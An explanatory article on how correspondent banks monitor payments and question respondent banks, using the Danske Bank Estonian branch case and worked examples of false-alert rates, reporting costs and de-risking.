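When a correspondent cannot explain a payment, it usually sends the respondent what bankers call a request for information, even though the respondent supplied much of the profile that made the payment look odd. For years, correspondents sent such requests to the Estonian branch of Danske Bank, Denmark's largest bank, and prosecutors and regulators have since published many of the answers. The case is therefore an unusually good test of how much questioning adds to monitoring.

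### From an alert to a decision

Suppose the New York bank has an alert on the company that sent $6 million from its account at the Lima bank to two trading firms in March. A reviewer first checks the New York bank's own records, public registers and the news. If these do not explain the payments, the New York bank sends the Lima bank a request for information.

FATF wants the request to concern the particular payment that raised the alert. How much the correspondent also asks about the customer depends on the risk. Most of the questions on FATF's list cover what a payment message leaves out, but the list also includes whether the customer's account is still open and whether the customer has links to a third party. For the March company, the New York bank might ask:

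- when the company opened its account, whether the account is still open, and how the Lima bank rates the company's risk
- who owns the company, and whether the owners have any connection with the two trading firms
- what the company bought for $6 million, with invoices and shipping documents
- why it paid in 30 equal amounts, and whether it had done anything similar before

The Lima bank may find some of this in its files, but it will probably have to ask the company for the invoices. By then the payment has usually gone through, so the answer can affect only what the New York bank does next.

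A good answer lets the New York bank close the alert. FATF expects respondents to reply promptly and in the detail requested, and a respondent that doesn't may look unable to manage its risks. The New York bank might then report its suspicion to the authorities and reassess the Lima bank as a customer. It can also refuse further payments from the March company, or restrict the whole account until the Lima bank improves its checks.

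The last step is to end the relationship. FATF requires this when the correspondent cannot manage the risk, but wants the correspondent to consider milder measures first, partly to prevent de-risking. The correspondent should explain its concerns to the respondent's senior managers and tell them what has to change. Depending on the concerns, it should also consider giving notice so that the respondent can find another bank. Notice protects honest customers from losing access to dollars overnight, but it also gives a bad respondent time to move suspicious payments to a correspondent that knows nothing about them.

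### What an answer is worth

The main weakness of a request for information is that the explanation comes from the party the correspondent is monitoring. FATF acknowledges that correspondent banking depends on mutual trust, especially trust that the respondent's controls work, but an alert may be a sign that those controls are failing.

How much an answer is worth can be put in numbers. Suppose that, after its own review, the New York bank puts the chance that the March company is laundering money at 10%. Suppose also that a careful and honest respondent can give a satisfactory explanation for 95% of legitimate payments but only 20% of illicit ones, because most launderers cannot produce convincing papers. A satisfactory answer from such a bank lowers the chance of laundering to about 2%:

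0.10 × 0.20 / (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 0.023

Now suppose the respondent's staff help launderers and can explain 90% of the illicit payments too. The same answer then lowers the chance only from 10% to 9.5%. The New York bank receives similar documents in both cases and may be unable to tell which kind of respondent sent them.

Sometimes the respondent knows the answer but will not give it. The New York Department of Financial Services (2020) described one such case in a consent order with Deutsche Bank, whose American units process dollar payments for foreign banks. In March 2007 a Deutsche Bank official asked FBME, a respondent bank run from Cyprus, about an offshore company. FBME replied that it had identified the company's owner but that Cypriot confidentiality law prevented it from sharing the details without a court order.

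Three years later Deutsche Bank flagged another payment involving the same company, noted that it had asked before, and kept its relationship with FBME. It decided to end the relationship only in July 2014, after the US Treasury had named FBME a primary money laundering concern. The American government then determined that the company's owner was a Russian businessman affiliated with a Syrian research facility that developed unconventional weapons. FBME may have described Cypriot law correctly, but Deutsche Bank learned nothing new about the owner from its reply.

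Each request also reveals to the respondent which payments the correspondent has noticed, and after a few dozen requests the respondent's staff may be able to guess roughly where the thresholds are. This knowledge can help an honest bank look harder at its own customers, but it also lets a dishonest bank tell its customers how to avoid the next alert.

### The branch and its customers

Danske Bank acquired its Estonian business in 2007, when it bought the Finnish bank Sampo, and turned it into a branch the following year. The business had long served people and companies from outside Estonia, many of them in Russia and other former Soviet states. Bruun & Hjejle's *Report on the Non-Resident Portfolio at Danske Bank’s Estonian branch* (2018) puts the number of these non-resident customers at between 3,000 and 4,000 at any one time, and about 10,000 in total between 2007 and 2015. Bruun & Hjejle,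 the Danish law firm that led the investigation for Danske Bank, also advises the bank on other matters and does not present the investigation as fully independent.

Many of the customers used shell companies and wanted to make payments in dollars, so the branch needed accounts at American banks. The main source on its dealings with those banks is the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Danske Bank A/S* (2022), which charged Danske Bank with conspiracy to commit bank fraud. The bank pleaded guilty. The prosecutors refer to three New York banks as U.S. Bank 1, U.S. Bank 2 and U.S. Bank 3. Each required information about the branch's controls and customers, and asked about particular payments. Between 2007 and 2016, the branch moved about $160 billion through American banks for its non-resident customers.

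Prosecutors argued that Danske Bank had deceived the American banks. Some of their evidence comes from employees of those banks, who had reason to stress how thorough the deception was. Each bank's records from the time are probably a better guide to what it knew than its employees' later statements about what they would have done.

### What U.S. Bank 1 noticed

U.S. Bank 1 made a routine compliance visit to the branch in September 2008. Branch employees told the visitors several things that were untrue, for instance that the branch had no representative offices in Moscow and that every customer had to attend a meeting in Estonia to open an account. But they also made some damaging admissions, which U.S. Bank 1 recorded in its notes:

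- Some customers were shell companies whose owners did not want anyone to know who they were.
- The branch had no automated monitoring and relied on staff to read through reports of transactions.
- It lacked the resources to deal with U.S. Bank 1's questions about suspicious payments.
- When U.S. Bank 1 questioned a customer's payments, the branch encouraged the customer to divide its activity among two or three entities, so that it would not attract the attention of U.S. Bank 1's monitoring.

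Until then, U.S. Bank 1 had believed that the branch closed the accounts of customers who attracted repeated questions, when its questions were actually helping the branch hide those customers.

Splitting the activity among several payers works because many monitoring rules apply to one payer at a time. The limit of $1 million in 30 days for new payers would catch the March company but miss seven companies sending about $857,000 each. If the New York bank also added up payments by payee, it could still notice that two trading firms had received $6 million from new payers. But the customer could use more payees too, and a respondent that has read all the correspondent's questions is well placed to suggest how many.

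U.S. Bank 1 responded to the admission in early November, writing that it was very concerned and asking the branch to stop the practice. If a customer wanted to reorganise its business after an inquiry, the branch was to alert U.S. Bank 1 and send details of the new structure. U.S. Bank 1 also asked for updates on the choice of an automated monitoring system.

Four days later, compliance executives from Danske Bank's head office joined a call with U.S. Bank 1 and retracted most of it. They said that U.S. Bank 1 had misunderstood, and that the branch did not advise customers to restructure. According to them, the branch sometimes told customers that their activity needed to be more transparent, and customers might respond by putting each line of business in a separate company. They also said that the group's monitoring software would reach Tallinn by the end of 2009. But earlier that year,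 Danske Bank's executive board had cancelled the plan to move the branch to the group's computer systems, because of the cost.

U.S. Bank 1 believed them. This was understandable, since the head office of a large Danish bank would normally be a more reliable source than a few employees in Tallinn. But of two incompatible accounts from the same respondent, U.S. Bank 1 had accepted the one that allowed the relationship to continue. Its request for details of new structures would have been a useful check if the branch had complied, but that request also relied on the branch to volunteer the information.

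### One closed account and three open ones

U.S. Bank 1 kept asking about particular customers. In December 2011 it asked about a company that the prosecutors call Shell Company-1, which appeared to be dealing with parties under American sanctions. The branch sent a form that named the company's owner. U.S. Bank 1 had also asked for any other information about the company or its affiliates that would help explain the activity. A relationship manager at the branch replied that there was none, although the owner had three other accounts there.

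In February 2012, U.S. Bank 1 told the branch to stop sending Shell Company-1's payments through the correspondent account, because news reports had linked the company to money laundering. The relationship manager replied that the branch had already been alerted and that the company no longer had an account. This was true but misleading, because the company had closed the account itself and its owner still used the branch through three other shell companies. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the branch on several occasions closed an account that U.S. Bank 1 had flagged and moved the owner's business to other entities.

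U.S. Bank 1 had asked about links to third parties, which are on FATF's list and were what mattered here. But it had no independent way to check the answer, and payments from the three other companies looked like they came from three unrelated customers.

The way the branch replied did not reveal that it was misleading U.S. Bank 1 either. U.S. Bank 1's employees felt that the branch answered promptly, although it did not always explain adequately why its customers were doing business with their counterparties. When one employee learned that owners were still using U.S. Bank 1 through other companies, she felt that nobody had ever misled her like this in her career. She changed the procedure so that respondents had to confirm in writing that they had stopped serving the owner as well as the company. The correspondent still has to take the respondent's word, but the respondent can no longer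 use the excuse that it was asked only about the company.

### The exit in 2013

By April 2013, U.S. Bank 1's main worries were that the non-resident business lacked transparency and that some customers were intermediaries sending payments for people U.S. Bank 1 could not identify. The branch replied that it had automated monitoring, visited its clients and prohibited third-party agents. None of these assurances was true. According to an internal audit memo in 2014, the branch had no automated monitoring system, and one would not have worked anyway because too much customer information was missing from the database.

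Even if the branch had tried to answer honestly, the intermediaries would have made it difficult. They were unregulated businesses with clients of their own, and the branch did not have full information about those clients. If U.S. Bank 1 had asked whose money an intermediary was sending, the branch would have had to ask the intermediary. A nested bank creates the same problem, but here no supervisor was checking whether the intermediary identified its clients.

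In June 2013 an executive at U.S. Bank 1 met Danske Bank's chief risk officer in London and asked the officer to confirm that the branch would follow head office's compliance principles. The chief risk officer inaccurately confirmed that it would. The executive then said that the payments were not transparent enough and were causing U.S. Bank 1 to report a significant amount of suspicious activity. Danske Bank's executives concluded that they would probably lose the account and began looking for what they called a "plan b".

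On 1 August the two banks agreed to close the account within 90 days. U.S. Bank 1 allowed the branch to leave voluntarily because it wanted to keep its relationship with the rest of Danske Bank. Between 2011 and 2013, U.S. Bank 1 had processed $34 billion for the non-resident customers.

The executive later said he would have tried to end the relationship immediately if he had known the branch had no automated monitoring. But the branch had told his bank in 2008 that it had none. Head office then promised new software by the end of 2009, and U.S. Bank 1 seems never to have found out whether it arrived.

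### U.S. Bank 3 takes the payments

Danske Bank already had a relationship with U.S. Bank 3, so it asked that bank for a new dollar account for the branch. In July 2013 a Danske Bank employee said the request was meant to concentrate the bank's payments with a limited number of providers. The employee knew that U.S. Bank 1 would no longer process the non-resident payments but did not tell U.S. Bank 3. U.S. Bank 3 could not have learned this from the payments, because a payment message does not record which correspondents have previously turned the customer away.

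U.S. Bank 3 asked for an overview of the branch's customers and for confirmation that head office held the branch to Danish standards. The same employee warned a superior that Danske Bank could not confirm this because the branch lacked appropriate transaction monitoring. The head of compliance still assured his colleagues that the branch met the standards, although he knew it did not check incoming payments against sanctions lists. He justified this by noting that U.S. Bank 3's own screening would reject payments that the branch failed to block.

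Each bank was now relying on the other. U.S. Bank 3 could accept customers it had not identified because the branch was supposed to have checked them, and Danske Bank could tolerate the branch's weak checks because U.S. Bank 3 was supposed to be screening the payments. But that screening could not make up for the branch's failure to find out who owned its customers.

The branch also gave false answers in U.S. Bank 3's due diligence questionnaires, including that it had no high-risk clients, and U.S. Bank 3 opened the account in October 2013. In July 2014, a Danske Bank compliance executive met U.S. Bank 3's staff and reassured them about Danske Bank's controls. The staff cancelled a planned visit to Estonia and decided to review a sample of the branch's payments instead. U.S. Bank 1 had learned of the branch's advice to its customers during a similar visit, and a sample of payments was unlikely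 to reveal that advice.

In December 2014, U.S. Bank 3 requested more information on the branch's audits and regulatory reviews. The same day, the compliance executive received a highly critical report from the Estonian supervisor. A branch employee drafted a detailed reply that disclosed severe deficiencies, but the executive edited it to make the problems look minor and left out the supervisor's report.

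Through monitoring, U.S. Bank 3 eventually reached a similar point to U.S. Bank 1. In May 2015 one of its officers reported suspicious payments to Danske Bank. He had already spoken to a relationship manager at the branch, who confirmed that Russians had set up the shell companies to hide their ownership. The officer asked Danske Bank not to send any shell company's payments through the account, and took the lack of objections to mean that it would comply.

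Danske Bank did nothing about the request for three months. It then sent more non-resident payments through U.S. Bank 3, because U.S. Bank 2 had decided to stop processing payments for the branch. From late 2015 until the non-resident business closed in January 2016, more than $200 million of these payments went through U.S. Bank 3, which noticed an increase in suspicious transactions. In total, U.S. Bank 3 processed about $3.8 billion for the non-resident customers, far less than U.S. Bank 1's $34 billion. But the branch had other routes, and about $40 billion in non-resident payments passed through the United States from 2014 to 2016.

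### Deutsche Bank's 340 suspicious transactions

Regulators have separately published an account of one of the branch's correspondents by name. Deutsche Bank opened an account for the branch in October 2007 and closed it eight years later. Its monitoring found a problem early, as the New York Department of Financial Services describes:

| Date | What Deutsche Bank noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
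| 2007 | A high-risk country, high-risk customers and many alerts | Gave the branch a risk score of 8 out of 10 |
| June 2008 | More alerts on non-resident customers with Russian or Latvian connections | Met the branch, which said it was moving away from non-resident customers |
| November 2009 | Little improvement, despite training it had given the branch's staff in July | Raised the score to 9 |
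| September 2010 | The volume and nature of suspicious activity, and inquiries from law enforcement | Raised the score to 10, the maximum |
| April 2011 | Continuing investigations into the branch's customers | Warned that it might close the account |
| November 2013 | More suspicious transactions, and a respondent that was not cooperating enough | Discussed closing the account, but kept it |
| October 2015 | 87 additional suspicious transactions that year | Closed the account |

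After visiting the branch in 2013, the director who oversaw the relationship for Deutsche Bank's American compliance department wrote in a draft memo that there was a basis for closing the account, and recommended limiting it to payments from customers who lived in Estonia. The limit would have removed the riskiest business without cutting off local customers. But the director does not appear to have sent the memo to anyone, and two weeks later argued for keeping the account while reducing the risk.

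Deutsche Bank kept the branch's account open partly because it believed it could control the risk and partly because the branch was important to its wider relationship with Danske Bank. The regulator criticised Deutsche Bank for lacking sufficiently specific criteria for ending a relationship, such as a pattern of high risk scores. A score of 10 therefore had no fixed consequence, and the branch kept its account for five more years after receiving one.

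Over the whole relationship, Deutsche Bank cleared 1,638,844 transactions for the branch, worth more than $267 billion. At least $150 billion of this came from Russia and other former Soviet states. Press reports in 2020 gave the same totals and said that Deutsche Bank had identified 340 of the transactions as suspicious, or about one in 4,800. The regulator's wording leaves unclear whether the 340 include the 87 from 2015. If they don't, the figure is about one in 3,800. The $267 billion is not comparable with the prosecutors' $160 billion, which covers only non-resident customers.

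One in 4,800 is not a detection rate, because nobody knows how many of the 1.6 million transactions were illicit. If 1% were illicit, there would have been about 16,400, and 340 would be roughly 2% of them. If 20% were, 340 would be about 0.1%. Both percentages assume that all 340 were illicit. The 340 also include only transactions that Deutsche Bank judged suspicious. Its systems may have raised many more alerts that reviewers closed, perhaps after an answer from the branch.

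The number of suspicious transactions a bank identifies is more informative about the respondent than about the payments. Deutsche Bank raised the branch's risk score to the maximum in a year when it identified just 21 suspicious transactions. Deutsche Bank did not need to find most of the illicit payments to conclude that the branch was high-risk.

Deutsche Bank later paid for staying. The New York regulator fined it $150 million in 2020 for failures that included this relationship, the one with FBME and its accounts for the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. A further $46.2 million penalty for the Estonian relationship came with the Federal Reserve's *Order to Cease and Desist* (2023). The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, found that Deutsche Bank had failed to reduce the risk sufficiently despite consistently high risk ratings and a high level of suspicious activity reporting. German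 prosecutors dropped a criminal investigation, but confirmed that Deutsche Bank had played a central role in processing suspicious payments for the branch's shell companies, according to ICIJ's *German prosecutors drop probe into Deutsche Bank ties to Estonian dirty money*. (ICIJ is the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists.)

### What the branch reported about its own customers

The branch, which was supposed to know its customers, had filed suspicious activity reports on 653 of the roughly 10,000 in its non-resident portfolio, about 6.5%. Over the same period, the Estonian authorities sent it inquiries about 1,007 customers in that portfolio.

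When Danske Bank's investigators went back through the portfolio, they had examined about 6,200 customers by September 2018 and found the vast majority suspicious. Bruun & Hjejle give the main reasons:

| Main reason for suspicion | Customers (approximate) |
|---|---|
| Shared an address, or another detail such as a telephone number, with other suspicious customers | 3,500 |
| Payments did not fit the revenue in publicly available documents | 1,700 |
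| Public reports linked the customer to a money laundering scheme | 500 |
| Other suspicious characteristics or behaviour | 450 |
| Payments with suspicious counterparties at other banks | 50 |

The investigators began with the customers who matched the most risk indicators, so the result does not show that most of the 10,000 were suspicious. They also used a low standard, counting a customer as suspicious if they had found a ground for suspicion and could not disprove it. They did not establish that any customer had laundered money, and they did not estimate the suspicious share of the payments, though they expected it to be large. Still, even if all the remaining customers were innocent, the branch had reported only about a tenth as many customers as the investigators found suspicious.

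The table also suggests that the correspondents could have learned more without the branch's help. The first two reasons account for about 5,200 of the 6,200 customers. A correspondent can count how many payers share an address and compare a British company's payments with its accounts in the public register. A whistleblower at the branch pointed to several British companies that had moved millions of dollars, some of it through the United States, while reporting no income or holdings. A correspondent would not have seen every payment or every shared telephone number, and checking thousands of payers takes time. But this evidence had an advantage over the branch's answers to a request for information, because the branch could not rewrite it.

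A count of reports can also mislead in the other direction. In March 2010, Danske Bank's executive board discussed the branch's 30% share of suspicious activity reports in Estonia. One participant attributed this to Danske Bank having higher standards than other Estonian banks. A bank with good controls and a bank with many criminal customers may both file a lot of reports, so no one can tell them apart by the number alone.

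### How far monitoring succeeded

Monitoring succeeded in identifying a bad respondent. U.S. Bank 1 was questioning suspicious customers by 2008, and Deutsche Bank gave the branch its worst possible score in 2010. The correspondents, working from payment messages and a few meetings, judged the branch more accurately than Danske Bank's internal auditors, who had much better access but gave its controls the best available rating in November 2012.

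Monitoring did much less to establish who was behind the payments, and it did not stop them. The correspondents depended on the branch to identify the owners, and the branch misled them. They could have stopped the payments themselves, but U.S. Bank 1 and Deutsche Bank each took about five years to act on a serious warning, and both had commercial reasons to stay on good terms with Danske Bank. Better models would not have shortened that delay, since the banks already had the warnings.

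In December 2013 the whistleblower, a senior employee at the branch, wrote to managers in Copenhagen about customers with false accounts. Auditors from outside the branch checked the customer files and confirmed within a few days that some customers were shell companies with false or insufficient information on file, which years of questions had not revealed. Access to the files had not been enough for the earlier audits, because they relied almost entirely on the branch's own employees. The new auditors did not depend on the branch's account, and they had an insider to tell them where to look.

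The correspondents had more influence by withdrawing than by asking questions. Losing the account at U.S. Bank 1 led Danske Bank's executives to order a review of the non-resident business, which found that the business was larger than they had thought and included unregulated intermediaries. They never properly completed the review, and the new account at U.S. Bank 3 reduced the urgency. Bruun & Hjejle date the real wind-down to the second half of 2015, after the branch had lost another dollar correspondent and the Estonian supervisor had issued its critical report.

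## How many alerts are false, and what false alarms cost

The correspondents were right to be suspicious of Danske Bank's Estonian branch, but most alerts are about legitimate payments. People who work in compliance often say that 90–95% of alerts are false. That is plausible, but the published evidence is thin, and none of it is specific to correspondent banking.

### Where the 90–95% comes from

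In *End the False Positive Alerts Plague in Anti-Money Laundering (AML) Systems*, a guest post on the website of the software company DataVisor, Furst attributes the figure to a report by the accounting and consulting firm PwC. He probably means a September 2010 paper, the oldest of four industry sources that Redhead cites for such estimates. The other three, from EY, Bain and McKinsey, date from 2018 to 2020. Redhead puts the overall range at about 70–95%.

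All four firms advise banks, so they have some interest in publishing a high number. Redhead's interviews are a useful check, because many of his interviewees had worked on monitoring inside banks. They most often put false alarms at 80–90% of alerts, and said that 2–10% of alerts led to a suspicious activity report. A few did better, including a European institution whose head of monitoring said that more than 30% of its alerts led to reports, and credited regular adjustment of the rules. The usual figures seem to have barely changed in decades, so the age of the PwC paper matters less, but they are still mostly estimates from memory.

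The closest thing to a count of false alerts comes from the Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness*, a 2018 survey of 19 American banks by a group that lobbies for them. In 2017 these banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed about 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or one report for every 25 alerts. If each report had come from a single alert, 96% of the alerts would have led to no report. But several alerts can lead to one report, and some reports start with a tip from staff, so the 96% is approximate.

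In all of these figures, a "false" alert is one that the bank's own reviewers did not find suspicious. Redhead defines a false positive as an alert that investigators judge neither unusual nor suspicious. An alert therefore counts as false even when a reviewer wrongly clears a launderer. Banks rarely find out about such mistakes because, as one of Redhead's interviewees pointed out, launderers don't call the bank the way fraud victims do.

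### What is different for a correspondent

No public figure appears to exist for the share of correspondent banking alerts that lead to a report. In the EY survey that Redhead cites, about 14% of alerts led to a report in retail banking, 5% in corporate banking, 1% in wealth management and 0.2% in capital markets. The highest figure is 70 times the lowest, so an average for all banks is a poor guide to any one business.

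Correspondents probably have a higher rate of false alerts than most banks. Redhead's interviewees said that 50–60% of alerts raised by staff who deal with customers lead to a report. Such staff have already ruled out the ordinary explanations. A relationship manager at the Lima bank would probably have known about the shoe retailer's contract and would not have raised the alert that the New York bank had to ask about.

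However, cross-border payments from a risky respondent may contain more crime than a retail bank's payments do, which would make more of the alerts correct. Seeing payments from many respondents may also make a correspondent's alerts more accurate.

Missing context could make a correspondent's monitoring look better than it is. A retail bank can often use its own files to clear an innocent customer. A correspondent that cannot do this may file a report to be safe, and the alert will then count as a success. If correspondents published their figures, a high share of alerts leading to reports might mean either good detection or reviewers who could not tell whether the payments were innocent.

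### Reports and convictions

A bank that files a report has not shown that anyone committed a crime. The Netherlands makes this explicit. Dutch institutions report "unusual" transactions, including any that exceed certain fixed thresholds, and the national agency then decides which of them to declare suspicious, according to FIU-the Netherlands' *Annual report 2025* (2026). (FIU stands for financial intelligence unit, the agency in each country that receives these reports.)

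The Wolfsberg Group's *Statement on Effective Monitoring for Suspicious Activity* (2024) cites published German figures on what happens to reports after filing. In 2022, Germany's FIU received 337,186 reports and forwarded 51,700 of them (15.3%) to law enforcement. Of the resulting cases on which the FIU received feedback, 95% closed without prosecution. If the same were true of all forwarded reports, about 2,600, or 0.8% of the reports received, would have led to a prosecution.

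Case outcomes in 2025 look similar. Reports to the FIU rose by 41% to 374,693, according to PayTechLaw's *FIU Annual Report 2025*, while the FIU passed on 67,024 analysis reports, 24% fewer than the year before. Prosecutors sent back 41,743 notices about case outcomes. About 96% concerned discontinued proceedings, and 1,669 concerned indictments, judgments, penalty orders or other court decisions.

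The earlier 15.3% and the 18% that can be calculated from these figures measure different things, because one analysis report can combine several banks' reports, as FIU Deutschland's *Jahresbericht 2024* explains. They therefore do not show that the FIU now forwards a larger share of reports. The number of reports also depends heavily on the rules for filing them. It fell in 2023 and 2024 after the German authorities drew up guidance on what banks need not report. PayTechLaw links the rise in 2025 mainly to banks, including some that were newly regulated and some that had expanded their business.

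The 0.8% figure also does not mean that the other 99.2% of reports were wrong. A prosecutor may drop a case because the evidence is too weak for court. The German FIU adds that investigators regularly use its information to pursue the crime that produced the money, such as fraud, even when the money laundering case does not succeed. PayTechLaw makes the fair objection that the FIU has not published solid data on how often this happens.

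A German case shows that a report can take months to prove useful. In February 2024 a bank filed a report on a customer. The FIU found nothing in it that the authorities did not already know, so anyone assessing the report that spring would have called it useless. In July a tax office passed on an anonymous complaint about a cryptocurrency investment scheme. The FIU then connected the February report and more than a dozen others to the same group of people, and traced 44 bank accounts to the main suspect.

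American figures also depend on what one counts. Bank Policy Institute members that kept records reported that law enforcement followed up on a median of 4% of their suspicious activity reports. But investigators can use a report without contacting the bank that filed it. *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), from FinCEN, the American FIU, counts 63.9 million searches of FinCEN's database of bank filings in a year. Of the criminal investigations the US tax authority opened that year, 11.7% began with a bank filing, but 88.6% had at least one filing about the main subject. Investigators seem to use these filings much more often to build a case than to start one.

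### Why most alerts are false even when the rules are good

A high share of false alarms does not require bad rules. It follows from how rare the crime is, through Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a cause after seeing some evidence:

P(illicit | alert) = P(alert | illicit) × P(illicit) / P(alert)

The left-hand side is the precision, the share of alerts that are correct. If b is the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate, this becomes:

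precision = d × b / (d × b + f × (1 − b))

Suppose a correspondent bank processes one million payments, of which 0.1% are illicit. Its monitoring flags 80% of the illicit payments and 2% of the legitimate ones. These numbers are invented, since nobody knows the true share of illicit payments or how much crime goes undetected.

| | Illicit | Legitimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 800 | 19,980 | 20,780 |
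| No alert | 200 | 979,020 | 979,220 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 20,780 alerts, 800 are for illicit payments, a precision of about 3.85%. So about 96% of the alerts are false, even though the system correctly classifies 98% of legitimate payments and 80% of illicit ones.

People often confuse the share of alerts that are false (96% here) with the share of legitimate payments that are flagged (2%). *Detecting Financial Crimes*, a white paper from Columbia University, gives 90–95% as the average "false-positive rate" of monitoring systems, clearly meaning the share of alerts that are false. In the statistical sense, a false-positive rate of 95% would mean that the bank flagged 949,050 of its 999,000 legitimate payments.

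Catching more criminals would barely change the precision. If the system detected all 1,000 illicit payments, the precision would rise only to 4.8%, because there would still be 19,980 false alarms. Reducing the false-positive rate has a much larger effect:

| False-positive rate | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 19,980 | 3.85% |
| 1% | 9,990 | 7.4% |
| 0.5% | 4,995 | 13.8% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 44.5% |
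| 0.08% | 799 | 50% |

For half the alerts to be correct, the bank would have to catch 80% of illicit payments while flagging only about one legitimate payment in 1,250, which is 25 times fewer false alarms than in the original example. Better models may achieve part of that reduction, but if a model halved the false alarms, more than nine in ten alerts would still be false.

The base rate matters just as much. The same rules would have a precision of 29% if 1% of the payments were illicit, but only 0.4% if 0.01% were. A rule that works well on one respondent's payments can therefore be nearly useless on another's, where illicit payments are rarer.

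The effect of an alert is easier to see in odds. An illicit payment is 40 times as likely to raise an alert as a legitimate one (80% against 2%), so an alert multiplies the odds of crime by 40, from 1:999 to 40:999, which is the same 3.85%. INFORMS's *10 Principles for Better Transaction Monitoring* (2025), an article from a professional society for operations research, suggests using this likelihood ratio, here 40, to measure the quality of a warning sign. A second, equally good and independent sign would raise the probability to about 62%. But warning signs in payment messages often have a common cause. A new company that sends large round sums to a single payee may raise three alerts for one innocent reason, such as buying a building in instalments.

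### The time of reviewers

If each alert in the example takes half an hour to review, all 20,780 take 10,390 hours, or about a year's work for six people. That is 13 hours for each illicit payment among the alerts, assuming the reviewers recognise every one. It excludes the time the respondent bank spends answering questions.

The Bank Policy Institute's survey is again the most concrete source on actual costs, though it is old. The 19 banks employed more than 14,000 people on anti-money-laundering compliance and spent about $2.4 billion. That is about $150 for each of their 16 million alerts, but the money also paid for checks on customers and 5.2 million reports of large cash transactions, so reviewing one alert must have cost less. Redhead combines two industry surveys to estimate that monitoring and reporting cost banks in the main markets more than $54 billion a year. The estimate is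 rough because one of the surveys covered only Europe. A specialist at a software vendor told him that people's time typically accounts for more than 90% of the cost of an alert.

A bank could save money by limiting alerts to the number its staff can review. According to Redhead, American authorities have fined banks for doing this because the limits caused the banks to miss activity they should have reported. But a bank that keeps every alert without hiring more staff may miss the same activity while the alerts wait in a backlog.

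### Defensive reporting

Reviewers who cannot decide whether a payment is suspicious often have good reason to report it anyway, because a report protects the bank if the customer later turns out to be a criminal. Bankers call this defensive reporting. Baer (2017), who then led a lobby group for large American banks and had an interest in lighter rules, told Congress that compliance officers had powerful incentives to raise as many alerts and file as many reports as possible.

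Suppose a report costs the bank $500 to prepare. Regulators discover only one in 20 failures to report an actual crime, and each one they discover costs the bank $2 million in penalties. The expected cost of failing to report a crime is then $100,000, so the bank saves money by filing whenever it thinks the chance of crime is above 0.5%. Out of 200 reports at that threshold, 199 would be about innocent customers, and someone outside the bank would have to read them.

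The Wolfsberg Group, whose members pay for this monitoring, likewise says that banks report activity matching a warning sign whenever they cannot fully verify that it is legitimate, and that they have lowered their threshold for filing over time. This should affect correspondent banks more than most, because they can rarely verify anything about an underlying customer themselves.

The group also criticises banks for measuring success by the number of alerts and cases, the number of warning signs they cover, and the ratio of alerts to reports. These figures measure the quantity of information and are a poor guide to whether it helps anyone. Some banks keep adding warning signs that, according to their own data, almost never lead to anything useful. Others adjust their systems to catch every case the bank has ever reported, which produces far too many alerts. The group sees no reliable evidence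 that the growing number of reports has brought a proportionate increase in useful information.

The ratio of alerts to reports is especially easy to improve without catching more illicit payments. If reviewers in the example reported only the 800 illicit payments, 3.85% of alerts would lead to reports. If they also reported a tenth of the false alarms to be safe, the figure would rise to 13.5%. The bank would look more than three times as accurate, but the authorities would only have received 1,998 more reports about legitimate payments.

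The group would rather judge reports by how useful the authorities say they were, but banks get little of this feedback. *Bank Secrecy Act*, a review by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found that the Treasury and some law enforcement agencies measured, for example, how many reports led to investigations, but did not consistently share the results with banks.

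The authorities also have limited time. Lithuania's Financial Crime Investigation Service (FCIS) received about 102,000 reports in 2025 and assigned 21,295 to its analysts for detailed work. It attributes much of the growth in reports to automated monitoring and AI at the banks. When software makes it easier to raise and report suspicions, more of the work shifts to the people who have to read the reports.

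### Delays and closed accounts

Most alerts do not delay a payment, but false alarms do more harm to customers when the bank holds payments until someone has reviewed them. The delay may also be a problem for the supplier, even if the bank eventually finds nothing wrong. If alerts fell at random, a false-positive rate of 2% would give an importer that sends 50 payments a year a 64% chance of at least one such delay. Alerts are not random in practice, so some importers would be delayed repeatedly and others never.

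False alarms can also make a respondent unprofitable. Suppose a small savings bank sends 30,000 payments a year through the New York bank and pays it $60,000 in fees. Due diligence on the savings bank costs $40,000. If 2% of the payments raise alerts and each alert costs $50 to review, the reviews cost another $30,000, and the New York bank loses $10,000 a year. If 0.08% raised alerts, the reviews would cost $1,200 and the New York bank would earn $18,800. At the higher rate, the New York bank could close the account because of the loss, even if it had found no criminals among the savings bank's customers.

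If many correspondents make the same calculation for a whole region, the result is de-risking. Greg Baer told the Senate in January 2018 that banks were leaving regions and businesses that regulators considered high-risk, because compliance was expensive and mistakes brought severe penalties (*Testimony of Greg Baer*). But false alarms are only one possible cause. FATF lists others, including low profits, damage to reputation, changes in banks' appetite for risk and conflicting rules, and notes that some banks leave purely for profit. So a count of closed accounts would not show how many closed because of false alarms.

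The BIS committee reported in July 2016 that some correspondents were also starting few new relationships. Some respondents were likely to keep their accounts, while others risked losing access to international payments altogether. The business was also becoming concentrated in fewer banks.

De-risking can also make monitoring harder. FATF worries that it pushes payments into channels with little or no regulation, where the authorities see less. A savings bank that loses its account at a New York bank might also regain access as a nested bank, through a larger respondent's account there. The New York bank would then know less about many of the same payments.

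### When many false alarms are worth it

A precision of 4% can still be acceptable. Doctors send many healthy people for further tests because missing a cancer is much worse than an unnecessary scan. The same reasoning applies to payments if reviewing an alert is cheap and missing a crime is expensive. In the example, the bank reviews 26 alerts for every correct one. At $50 each, that comes to about $1,300, a good price for stopping a large fraud.

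Law enforcement tends to agree. Doubling the $5,000 threshold for reporting suspicious transactions would have cut suspicious activity reports by 21% in 2018, but agencies told GAO they were concerned about losing information. In FinCEN's survey of people who use its database, 91% of those who search it found the information valuable. The survey is weaker evidence than it seems. FinCEN acknowledges that a low response rate may limit its usefulness, and the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objects that investigators will always value more information. The institute also argues that searches of people's financial records should require a warrant. On that view, a report about an innocent customer harms that customer even if nobody acts on it.

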